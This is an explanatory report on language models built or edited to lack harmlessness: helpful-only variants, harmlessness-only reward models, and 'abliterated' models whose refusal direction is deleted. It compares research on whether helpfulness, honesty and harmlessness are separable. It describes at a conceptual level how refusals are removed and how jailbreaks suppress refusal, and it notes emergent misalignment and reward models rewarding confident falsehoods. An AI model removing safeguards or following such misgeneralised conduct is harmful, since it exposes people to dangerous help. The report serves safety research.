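# Empirical evidence from helpful-only, refusal-ablated and harmlessness-only language models

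## The three values and the ways of leaving one out

An AI assistant starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and most want it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers have also made models that lack one of these values, or have one and little else. A helpful-only model follows the user's request even when the request is unethical, either because it never had harmlessness training or because someone undid that training. A harmlessness-only model has learned only to judge which of two responses is less harmful, and in practice it is a scoring model that is not used for conversation. A refusal-ablated model, which hobbyists call "abliterated", is a downloadable model whose internal parameters someone has edited so that it stops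 declining requests.

People built most of these models for practical reasons, but the models also bear on the open question of whether the three values are separate inside an assistant. If the values are separate, a developer can loosen a model's refusals without making it less truthful, and a person who strips the refusals from a downloaded model changes nothing else. If they share internal mechanisms, either change may cause other damage, some of which may be hard to notice.

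### What each value asks

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic called an AI "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless, which became the usual way to state the aim. They chose these three words for being simple and memorable, and because the words seem to cover most of what people want from such a system.

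A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, without wasting words, and asks for details it needs. It also uses some judgement about what the user is really after. If a user wants to build a website in assembly language, a low-level language badly suited to the job, the assistant should ideally suggest doing it another way.

An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, so when it claims 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. It must also be honest about its own abilities. Implying that it can book a flight when it can't is dishonest, even in a modest tone. Askell and colleagues thought honesty was the most objective of the three values, and so the one developers could train with the least human judgement.

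Harmlessness is the broadest of the three values. The assistant should not be offensive or discriminatory, even by implication. It should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and ideally recognize disguised requests for such help. It should take care when its advice could have serious consequences for someone. Askell and colleagues added that what counts as harmful varies with the culture, the user and the setting.

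Refusal is therefore only one part of harmlessness. A model that no longer refuses to explain bombs might still avoid slurs and answer a question about medication carefully, and a test that counts refusals would miss both. The definitions also overlap. Askell and colleagues included an exception for harmful tasks in their definition of helpfulness, so by that definition a model that helps with a bank robbery has not been purely helpful. Most later work uses "helpful" more narrowly to mean doing what the user asks, and "helpful-only" uses this narrower sense. Even so, careful medical advice is helpful, honest and harmless at once, so when a model stops giving it, it is not obvious which value the model has lost.

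### From comparisons to conduct

The classic method trains a model on a large number of choices between pairs of responses, rather than directly on these definitions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected these choices in two separate sets, which made it easy to leave one set out.

For the helpfulness set, paid crowdworkers gave the model any text-based task, such as editing a document or talking through a decision. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the better one. For the harmlessness set, the crowdworkers tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a robbery, and picked the more harmful of the two responses. The other response was therefore judged less harmful. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

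The instructions for the helpfulness set asked for the more helpful *and honest* response. Bai and colleagues did not otherwise focus on honesty, because they expected other techniques to train it better. A model trained only on the helpfulness set has therefore had some training in honesty too, despite the label "helpful-only".

The next step turns the choices into numbers. A reward model, also called a preference model, reads a response in its context and gives it a score r. The standard formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

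P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores −0.5. Then r(B) − r(A) is −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability is 1/1.135, or 0.88. The reward model predicts that about 88 raters in 100 would choose A. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 11.5 and 9.5 would give the same probability, and two equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the error is 0.13 and the parameters change little; if the rater chose B, it is 2.13, and training raises B's score and lowers A's.

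The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Over many rounds, the assistant's behaviour shifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each response a single score. A response can earn 1.5 for being accurate, for being polite or for declining a nasty request, and the assistant's training doesn't score these qualities separately. The score is also only an estimate of what raters want. To test how far it could be trusted, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher average scores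 than the other, because the assistant had begun to fit the quirks of the reward model it was trained against. When an assistant seems to take a value too far, part of the reason may be that the score is an imperfect measure of that value.

### Four interventions that are easy to confuse

"Removing the safety training" can mean at least four different operations, which support different conclusions, though writers often speak of it as one. As a running example, suppose a tester finds that an altered model gives false answers more often than the ordinary assistant.

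The clearest case is a model that never had harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues made such models by training on helpfulness comparisons alone, and crowdworkers found them far easier to provoke into harmful responses than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They also noted that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI instruction-following model, had no harmlessness training. The proper comparison for a helpful-only model is one that starts from the same language model and learns from both sets. If the helpful-only model gives more false answers, something in the harmlessness data was probably supporting honesty.

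But a model without harmlessness training has still been trained on a great deal of human writing, including moral argument and examples of decent conduct. Before anyone had trained models on harmlessness comparisons, Askell and colleagues gave plain language models a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 invented conversations with an assistant. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, resisting manipulation or objecting to bad behaviour. The models still often avoided harmful conduct, apparently because doing so fitted the character the prompt described. So when a helpful-only model declines a request, the cause may be what it learned in pretraining about how assistants behave, rather than its helpfulness training.

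A developer can also start from a finished assistant and undo the harmlessness training, for instance by training it further with a reward that no longer favours refusals. Traces of the original training may remain in this model. The hypothetical rise in false answers is also harder to interpret here, since the second round of training may have disturbed honesty by accident. But this design can show how deeply the original training changed the model, which can't be studied in a model that never had that training.

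In training on examples of compliance, someone collects harmful requests, pairs each with a response that carries it out, and trains the model on the pairs. This differs from undoing, although the two look similar and people often group them together, because each pair shows an assistant knowingly helping to do harm. The model may learn more from that than a willingness to answer. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful conduct that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. If a model trained on compliance gives more false answers, it may have learned to be a bad character, in which case the result would be weak evidence about whether honesty depends on harmlessness. An experimenter could check by running the same amount of training on harmless examples, or on harmful requests with different kinds of answer.

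The remaining method involves no further training. An experimenter finds a refusal direction, a vector in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) whose removal reduces refusals, and edits the model so that this vector has no effect. The model isn't trained on harmful examples, so it doesn't learn anything new from them. The weakness of this method is that the edit may affect more than refusal. If the model gives more false answers afterward, that could mean that refusal and honesty share a mechanism, or only that the vector also carried unrelated information the model needed.

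### Why developers build helpful-only models

The developers of the leading assistants make the most capable helpful-only models, mainly for measurement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the tests behind the release, describes a "helpful-only" version that exists during training and "does not include any safeguards". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for the November successor, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful differences in the opening part, where Anthropic had put this definition in September.

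If a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and the model refuses every question, it scores near zero and the developer learns nothing about what it can do. This matters because a user may find a way around the refusals, or a thief may steal the model's parameters and train the refusals out.

When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, refusals tended to lower the scores in exercises with human experts and in automated tests about known weapons, so Anthropic took several of the reported scores from an earlier helpful-only version. It ran the automated tests about novel weapons on the final model. Outside evaluators may also receive a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

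Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of influence campaigns, which the fully trained model refused to run. The helpful-only version took part, but its results were well below what an autonomous operation would need. Without that version, Anthropic would have known that Opus 5 was unwilling to run the campaigns but not whether it could. In the same kind of test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic treated that result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people.

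A helpful-only model may still refuse some requests. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 refused, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions about risk. The result is more relevant to whether the three values can be separated, because some tendency to refuse remained despite the attempt to leave it out.

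Leaving out harmlessness may also have had a side effect. Expert testers complained of overconfident plans, figures for doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, and errors of a factor of ten or more. Anthropic saw some of these faults in Mythos 5.1 itself but thought they might be worse in the helpful-only version. The comparison doesn't show that leaving out harmlessness reduces honesty, because the helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training and may have been less polished in every respect.

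The terms are also ambiguous. Anthropic describes the helpful-only version in one place as having had its harmlessness safeguards removed, and elsewhere refers to testing models without harmlessness training. These phrases could describe a model that never had the training or one that had it and lost it. The word "safeguards" can also refer to protections outside the model. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same trained model with the same parameters, but they differ in the protections around it, such as the classifiers that block certain exchanges about biology or hacking. Removing an outside filter doesn't change whatever values the model has, so Mythos 5.1 is not the helpful-only version of Fable 5.1, although Anthropic describes it as having no safeguards. Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do.

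Leaving out harmlessness may also be less clearly defined than it was in 2022, when Bai and colleagues had two separate datasets and could leave one out. Anthropic now says that it trains Claude towards the values in a written constitution. The constitution describes a whole character, so someone has to decide which parts count as harmlessness before leaving them out.

### Three senses of "separable"

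People who disagree about whether the values are separable often mean different things by "separable". Behavioural separability means that removing one value does not change the behaviour that expresses the others. Representational separability means that the values rest on different features inside the model, so changing one set of features leaves the rest intact. Training separability means that a developer can train one value without making another better or worse.

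A model can have one of these values and lack another. Imagine an assistant with a single internal feature that becomes active whenever a conversation turns risky. The feature leads the assistant to refuse dangerous requests and to add warnings about drug doses. A developer trains the assistant to stop refusing but keep giving the warnings. The refusals disappear, while the warnings remain and the answers are as accurate as before. By the behavioural test, the assistant now has one value without another. But if someone deletes the feature from the original assistant, the refusals and the warnings both disappear, because both depended on it. The developer's training had weakened the link between the feature and refusal without changing the feature itself.

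Even if a model keeps its values on entirely separate features, the data can make it impossible to train on one value without affecting another. Suppose that in almost every harmlessness comparison the less harmful response is a curt non-answer. Because raters had only these responses to choose from, training on their choices will teach the assistant to be curt, which makes it less helpful. Something like this could have happened with the data of Bai and colleagues, whose crowdworkers picked the *more* harmful response at each step and so made their conversations steadily worse. Bai and colleagues thought this was a good way to explore bad behaviour but probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

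The four interventions do not test these claims equally well. Comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with harmlessness data and one without, is the most direct test of training separability. Deleting a direction is the most direct test of representational separability, provided the deletion is precise. All four interventions give some evidence about behaviour, but only about the behaviour that testers measured. If a tester checks refusals and general knowledge and finds general knowledge unchanged, honesty under pressure may still have shifted considerably.

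## Three views on whether the values can be separated

Researchers who study these altered models disagree about what the alteration removes. Some think harmlessness is a superficial layer that a developer can remove without changing anything else. Others think the values are so entangled that removing one changes the rest. A third group thinks most of the experiments remove only refusal, which is a behaviour, and so reveal little about the value behind it. This report calls these the detachable, entangled and behaviour-only views. They are not organised schools, and some researchers whose work supports a view would accept only part of it.

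### Harmlessness as a detachable layer

An assistant learns its language, its facts and most of its reasoning in pretraining, and learns to refuse only later, from far less data. It would therefore not be surprising if refusal were easy to remove. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this view in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They deleted a refusal direction from a range of downloadable chat models and wrote that the edit "surgically disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities". Their preliminary experiments also suggested that the edit did not change a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal.

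The word "surgical" has a geometric basis. Many researchers suspect that language models represent concepts as directions in their activation space, which has thousands of dimensions. Deleting one direction leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. A concept whose direction lies at any other angle to the deleted one is weakened. If c is the cosine of that angle, a vector of length 1 shrinks to √(1 − c²), so it keeps 99.5% of its length when c is 0.1 and 80% when c is 0.6. On the detachable view, honesty and ordinary helpfulness are close to the case where c is 0.1.

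*SafeSeek* (2026) extends the idea from directions to circuits, which are sets of model components that together carry out a task. It describes the circuits behind safe behaviour as "inherently sparse and separate from utility-related ones", where "utility" means general usefulness.

Arditi and colleagues claimed less than the full detachable view. They wrote about refusal and capabilities rather than harmlessness and honesty, and they warned that they did not know what their direction meant, since it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The view that *harmlessness* can be removed without damaging the other values needs two further assumptions, that refusal makes up most of what harmlessness training contributes and that a model's honesty survives the edit as well as its factual knowledge does. A defender can support the first by arguing that decent conduct in ordinary conversation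 comes mostly from pretraining, as Askell and colleagues' experience with prompted models suggests, and so was not part of what harmlessness training added.

If the view is right, a developer can treat a helpful-only model as the ordinary assistant with its willingness changed, and can apply the results of a weapons test on one directly to the other. But Arditi and colleagues took clean removal as a sign that safety training is brittle, because anyone who can download a model can make the same edit.

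### The values as entangled

Training adjusts a network's parameters together to reduce a single error, and it doesn't reward the network for keeping its values separate. If one neuron, a single unit of the network, can serve two purposes, training may well use it for both. People who hold the entangled view therefore expect values to overlap by default, and think anyone who claims they are cleanly separated has to prove it.

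Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, make this argument about training objectives. They compared reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, and concluded that the tension is "not merely a behavioural trade-off but a representational interference problem". Interference means that the two values compete for the same neurons, so learning one damages the model's representation of the other. Without interference, a reward model could represent both values accurately and still have to rank one above the other. Overlap alone would not show interference, since a shared neuron might track something both values need, such as whether a response addresses the question. Tanwar and Atanasova make the stronger claim, for small reward models only, that the two objectives use many of the same neurons in incompatible ways.

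Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue against the idea that safety occupies a separate part of a model. Some proposed defences try to protect a "safety subspace", a set of directions in a model's parameters that supposedly holds what safety training added. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that these are just directions along which any further training has a large effect. Training along them on mathematics makes a model better at mathematics, and training on harmful answers makes it more harmful. Blocking changes in those directions therefore limits how much the model changes, but does not control whether the change is for the better.

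The two teams draw different lessons for developers. Tanwar and Atanasova hope that researchers can learn to disentangle what the neurons encode, which would mean that the interference comes from the limits of current methods. Ponkshe and colleagues see a fundamental limit, at least for defences that rely on finding a linear subspace.

The entangled view also has a version about conduct. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared edited models with their originals on a stock-picking task and concluded that an uncensored model is "not the base model minus refusals". Fafuła considers the alternative that the edit merely releases opinions the model already had but that refusals had held back. To distinguish this from real damage, Fafuła suggests choosing a task that contains nothing to refuse and comparing several edited models, because a general loss of inhibition should push them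 all in the same direction. Entanglement predicts no particular direction, since the effect depends on how each model's internals are connected. Almost any reliable change in conduct will therefore fit the entangled view, which makes it hard to refute.

One value can also affect another without any overlap in neurons, if a model draws a broad lesson from narrow training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had learned to answer every query, including requests for cruel insults. They described some of its bad conduct as "misalignment generalization from our helpful-only training process". In other words, a model rewarded for insults on request may start to offer them unasked. They also said the problem was confined to a few narrow areas, so their findings support only a limited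 form of the view.

### Refusal as a behaviour rather than a value

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that representing a request as harmful and refusing it are distinct events inside a model, and that either can occur without the other. A model may refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room although it internally represents the question as harmless. It may also comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals, while still representing the request as harmful. On the behaviour-only view, most refusal experiments have changed whether the model refuses without changing whether it represents requests as harmful.

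Zhao and colleagues hold that the refusal direction mainly carries surface signals of refusal. They ask whether safety training gives a model any deeper understanding of harm or only teaches it when to refuse. They point to the superficial alignment hypothesis, Chunting Zhou and colleagues' 2023 proposal that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly shapes the format of its answers.

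Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, offers a developmental version, in which a model acquires its moral comprehension in pretraining and later training adds a narrow gate that controls whether the model refuses. In some models the gate responds to little more than a cue that something harmful is present, and draws on hardly any of the model's moral knowledge. The ease of removing refusal would then show that the gate is shallow, and the moral knowledge would remain in place. Reblitz-Richardson does not extend this account to every model, and treats Meta's Llama as an exception.

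*HARC* (2026) uses the same distinction to propose a way to make models safer. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks succeed by suppressing refusal, whether or not the signal for harm is still present, and suggests coupling refusal with that signal.

People who hold the behaviour-only view agree with Arditi and colleagues that refusal can be removed fairly cleanly, but they disagree about what the model loses. If harmlessness itself is the part that was removed, the edited model no longer has that value, but if refusal is only one expression of harmlessness, the model may still have the rest of it.

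That "may" matters because a model can recognise harm and still cause it, as a con artist does. To show that a value has survived, one would need evidence that the recognition still affects what the model does, for instance that it adds a warning or picks the safer of two ways to do a job. Zhao and colleagues call their argument an existence proof, tested mainly on fairly small models, and allow that harmfulness and refusal could be interleaved in other ways.

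### Four questions that divide the views

The views make different predictions on four testable questions. Few of the papers address all four, so some entries in the table extend an argument beyond what the paper states.

| Question | Detachable view | Entangled view | Behaviour-only view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the training objectives conflict by nature or because of the data? | Because of the data, except where the help requested is itself harmful | Partly by nature, because the values compete for the same neurons | Because of the data, which often treat refusing as if it were the whole of harmlessness |
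| Does a model without refusals still recognise harm? | Yes, as part of its general knowledge | Less well than before | Yes, about as well as before |
| Does deleting refusals change unrelated conduct? | Hardly at all | Yes, and the change can differ between models | Only if the edit was imprecise |
| Do helpful-only models misbehave on ordinary requests? | No | Yes, because lessons from harmful requests spread | Only if their training taught bad conduct; a lack of refusals is not enough |

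Everyone can agree that the training objectives sometimes conflict. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a US senator's home address. A response that supplies an address is more helpful, and one that declines is less harmful. The paper also describes pairs of refusals with the same ending, where the helpfulness and harmlessness scores conflict only because of phrasing. Its phishing example falls between these cases. A reply that refuses to help with a fraudulent website but offers lawful guidance is much more helpful than a bare refusal and only slightly less harmless. The dispute is about how much conflict would remain if developers collected more replies like that one and discarded conflicts caused only by phrasing. Evidence from inside a model can't settle this alone, because conflicting training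 data could be the only reason a network uses a neuron in two incompatible ways.

The question of whether an edited model still recognises harm mainly tests the entangled view. A clear "yes" would fit both of the other views, as leftover knowledge on the detachable view and as a sign that the basis of the value is intact on the behaviour-only view. A "no" would be harder to reconcile with either, but Arditi and colleagues are cautious about what their direction means, and if it represents danger, deleting it could remove some of the model's recognition of danger along with its refusals. The answer may also depend on the method, since asking the edited model whether a request is harmful and reading the answer from its activations may give different results.

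Arditi and colleagues and Fafuła disagree about unrelated conduct partly because they are discussing different things. Arditi and colleagues' claim of minimal effect is about capabilities, such as answering exam questions. Fafuła's claim is about disposition, meaning which way a model leans when the evidence doesn't decide the matter. An edited model could keep every exam score and still become more optimistic, in which case both would be right about what they measured. The full detachable view requires the stronger claim that dispositions don't change either. On the behaviour-only view, any change would be a side effect of an imprecise edit and would be little evidence about values. An experimenter could test part of that explanation by deleting a random direction and seeing whether conduct shifts as much. If it does, the cause is editing in general; otherwise, it is something specific to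 the refusal direction.

The answer for helpful-only models depends on what counts as misbehaviour. A helpful-only model that explains how to pick a lock for a burglar is doing what its developers built it to do. A cruel or dangerous answer to an innocent request, such as a question about a problem at work, is more revealing, because the user never wanted it and it fails even by the narrow standard of helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on unsafe answers in one area might make a model unsafe in others because the training may act on refusal signals that are similar for all kinds of harm. That would explain why compliance spreads from one kind of harmful request to another, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model would be malicious towards someone with an innocent question. The training method also matters. OpenAI's researchers first filtered refusals out of the model's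 training data and then rewarded it for answering everything. The second step, like training on examples of compliance, may teach more than willingness to answer, so a model that had been through only the first step would give a cleaner test.

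## Reward models trained on one value alone

Reward models are the simplest place to look for a conflict between values. They only score responses, and a researcher can train two that are identical except for the comparisons they learned from. Bai and colleagues ran this experiment in 2022 on models that were large at the time. Tanwar and Atanasova revisited it in 2026 with much smaller models and also examined individual neurons.

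### The mixing experiment of 2022

Bai and colleagues had about 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and more helpfulness comparisons. To keep the amount of training constant, they limited every training set to 42,000 comparisons and varied only the mixture, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. They trained models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters this way and tested each on new comparisons of both kinds.

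Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below chance on the other. Each test item offers two responses, so a model that had learned nothing about the value in question would agree with the raters about half the time, usually on 40 to 60 of 100 pairs. If a model gets only 20 right, reversing the sign of all its scores would give it 80. It must therefore have learned something that reliably separates the two responses, but it usually gives the higher score to the one the raters rejected.

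A reward model trained on one value may learn something much narrower than that value. For example, it may learn from harmlessness data only that the more reluctant reply tends to win. The reluctant reply tends to lose in helpfulness comparisons, so the model will be wrong on them more than half the time, even if it doesn't represent helpfulness at all. Below-chance scores therefore show that the two sets of labels reward opposite things on some feature the model uses, but not that the values themselves are opposites.

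Mixing the data removed most of the problem, particularly in large models. Their average accuracy over the two tests rose steeply once the training set included both kinds of data, then stayed nearly flat across a wide range of mixtures. Small models improved more gradually, and their accuracy peaked more clearly at one mixture. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of conversation and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models can do this better.

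Another of their experiments makes this plausible. They measured how far a prompt's internal activations lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts, using no harmful examples. At best, this distance was greater for a random harmlessness prompt than for a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. Larger models separated the prompts better here too.

Bai and colleagues also tried changing the importance of the harmlessness data instead of its quantity. They trained on the total error

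L = L(helpfulness) + λ · L(harmlessness)

with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cost the smallest model 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, and the largest only 1.5%. A moderate weight of 2 or 3 gave a better average over both tests than a weight of 1, presumably because it made up for the smaller number of harmlessness comparisons.

Learning two tasks together does not always hurt performance. When the same researchers added comparisons of text summaries to the mixture, large models did as well on everything as models trained on each task separately. The conflict was specific to helpfulness and harmlessness, at least as these datasets defined them.

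### Confident errors about honesty

Training a reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness did not reliably teach it honesty. Bai and colleagues tested their 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on both datasets, on hand-written comparisons covering all three values. It chose the better response 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%. But it was confidently wrong in three cases, all of which were failures of honesty.

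In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly favoured a fluent but incorrect explanation over a reply that apologised for not knowing and suggested a Google search. The favoured reply claimed to have done the search already, and it misstated both the number of electors and the number of votes needed to win.

Anthropic's researchers had written these replies, while the training data contained only responses written by models, so part of the problem may have been that the text was unfamiliar. The raters probably contributed as well. Despite the instruction to favour honest responses, they often preferred ones containing web links that didn't work, and a reward model trained on the preferences of people who don't check facts will learn to reward responses that appear knowledgeable.

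Newer reward models have a similar weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that a competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a correct answer that expresses uncertainty, then a wrong answer that expresses uncertainty, and a direct wrong answer last. Every model tested significantly preferred the direct wrong answer to the uncertain wrong one. Adding uncertainty to the correct answer also lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A correction based on the models' internal representation of expressed uncertainty reduced the bias in all of them, so they had some usable information about uncertainty but scored it badly.

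### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova used six small language models: three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model on helpfulness comparisons, on harmlessness comparisons and on both, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 54 reward models. The training data came from the public version of the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected.

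Many of the tests came from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which each item pairs a better response with a worse one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Its items from XSTest include harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and safe questions with alarming words in them, which a model should answer. Its items from AlpacaEval pair a strong assistant's answer with a weaker one's. Its items from LLMBar (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*) include pairs where the worse answer is meant to look attractive.

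| Test (chance is 50%) | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| AlpacaEval, hard pairs | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| LLMBar, "neighbor" pairs | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

The two XSTest rows show that the harmlessness-trained models had learned little about harm. They scored the refusal higher for 98.7% of the harmful requests, but also for 94.2% of the safe ones. Helpfulness-trained models favoured the refusal for only 11.5% of harmful requests and 8.6% of safe ones, so they did not distinguish well between the two either. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did better, though far from perfectly, favouring the refusal for 86.1% of harmful requests and 36.1% of safe ones.

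This makes sense if a reward model learns only the distinctions its training data require. When every training conversation comes from someone trying to provoke bad behaviour, the model can do well by always favouring refusals. It has to distinguish dangerous requests from innocent ones only when the training data contain both.

Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise what joint training loses. They define a measure called behavioural retention. Let C(H), C(S) and C(HS) be the sets of test items that the helpfulness-trained, harmlessness-trained and jointly trained models get right. Then

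retention = |C(HS) ∩ (C(H) ∪ C(S))| / |C(H) ∪ C(S)|

Retention is the share of items solved by at least one specialist that the jointly trained model also solves. If the specialists solve 80 items between them and the joint model solves 48 of those, retention is 0.6. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tests and 0.623 on harmlessness tests. It ranged from 0.238 on LLMBar's neighbor pairs to 0.958 on the hard AlpacaEval pairs.

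These averages are less bad than they look. If one specialist always favours answering and the other always favours refusing, one or the other will be right on each item, so retention equals the joint model's accuracy. This nearly happened with dangerous requests, where retention was 0.426 and accuracy 0.416. A model that guessed at random would retain about half of the paired items. On *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor with four options per item, guessing would retain about a quarter.

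The low score on dangerous requests is still a failure, but the mix of training data may be partly responsible. The public dataset has almost three helpfulness comparisons for each harmlessness comparison. Bai and colleagues found that small models were especially sensitive to this balance, and they got better averages by giving harmlessness more weight. The same adjustment might remove some of what looks like interference between the two values.

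Joint training also made the scores less decisive. Even when the jointly trained models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists'. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder version of this: their reward models trained on both values were slightly underconfident, while those trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated.

### Neurons that serve both values

To locate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, Tanwar and Atanasova ablated (set to zero) the tenth of neurons with the highest average activation on each kind of data. Ablating the harmlessness neurons of harmlessness-trained models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. Ablating the helpfulness neurons of helpfulness-trained models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about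 5. The researchers concluded that each set of neurons supports its own objective and hinders the other.

A weaker preference for refusals would explain much of this more simply. After ablation, the harmlessness-trained models fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on XSTest's harmful requests and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on its safe ones. Both figures moved towards 50%, as they would if the preference had weakened. Any damage that weakens a one-sided preference will improve results wherever the preference was wrong. The ablated models' scores also bunched closer to zero, which fits this explanation. Ablating random neurons had less effect, but that shows only that the chosen neurons are important.

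The results on shared neurons are harder to explain away. About half of all the neurons listed for the two specialists appeared on both lists, whereas random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer would have overlapped by about 30%. In the jointly trained models, ablating the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Ablating the neurons unique to either list never lowered scores by more than 1.2 points. An overlap of this size makes the shared group about twice as large as either unique group, which is too small a difference to explain the gap.

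But a neuron that is active on almost all text would appear on both lists, and removing it would hurt performance generally. So Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activations of the shared neurons from each specialist into the jointly trained model and checked whether the two copies changed its accuracy in the same direction. They scored each test +1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for no effect. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.5, while random neurons and the neurons unique to each specialist both averaged +0.375.

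This is decent evidence that the shared neurons carry the opposing preferences, at least on the eight harmlessness tests. On helpfulness tests the score was close to zero (−0.039). One specialist favours refusals and the other favours answers, so copying one into the joint model was always likely to counteract the effect of copying the other.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in larger chat models, with about 7 billion parameters, in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They selected the neurons whose activations changed most during safety training, which helps exclude neurons that are always active. Copying the activations of about 5% of neurons from the safety-trained model into the model from before that training restored 90% of the safety performance. The neurons important for safety and for helpfulness overlapped heavily, while those for reasoning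 were distinct. Setting the shared neurons to the pattern that helpfulness training produces made the model less safe, and setting them to the pattern from safety training made it less helpful.

### Does harmlessness training help against misleading answers?

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude, surprisingly, that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive or superficially helpful answers. Their evidence is mainly the LLMBar result, in which harmlessness-trained models chose the better answer in 64% to 74% of the adversarial pairs, depending on the subset, and helpfulness-trained models in only 21% to 41%. If this were right, it would count against the view that helpfulness and harmlessness compete, since training for harmlessness would improve a model's judgement of helpful answers.

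Another explanation is possible, because a reward model that simply favoured worse-looking answers would do well on these pairs. For the neighbor subset, Zeng and colleagues had a fairly weak model answer an instruction correctly, then paired its answer with one that a stronger model or a person had written for a similar but different instruction. The second answer was therefore often better written but beside the point. They then had ChatGPT-based evaluators judge the pairs and discarded those that most of the judgements got right, which left pairs where the better answer tends to look worse.

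It would also do badly on ordinary comparisons, where the better answer usually looks better. The harmlessness-trained models did, scoring 18%, 16% and 38% on the three AlpacaEval subsets. They also scored 44%, slightly below chance, on the LLMBar pairs that came from existing preference data and weren't designed to mislead. Real resistance to misleading answers shouldn't make a model choose a weak answer over a good one when neither is misleading.

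The differences among the six base models are also what a general preference for worse-looking answers would produce. The harmlessness-trained GPT-2 models had the strongest reversal on easy AlpacaEval pairs, scoring 7% to 8%, and did best on the LLMBar pairs with instructions rewritten by GPT-4, scoring 70% to 76%. The SmolLM2 models scored 22% to 35% on the first test and 54% to 58% on the second. With only two model families, this pattern could have other causes.

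The poor results of the helpfulness-trained models are also less damning than they seem. Zeng and colleagues designed the adversarial pairs to mislead a judge with ordinary preferences, so evaluators based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon also scored below chance on them. Harmlessness training may still help slightly. On the factuality items of *RewardBench 2*, the harmlessness-trained models scored 33% and the helpfulness-trained models 28%, where guessing gives about 25%. A fair test would use pairs matched for length and polish, so that a preference for plain answers could not raise a model's score.

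### What small models can tell us about large ones

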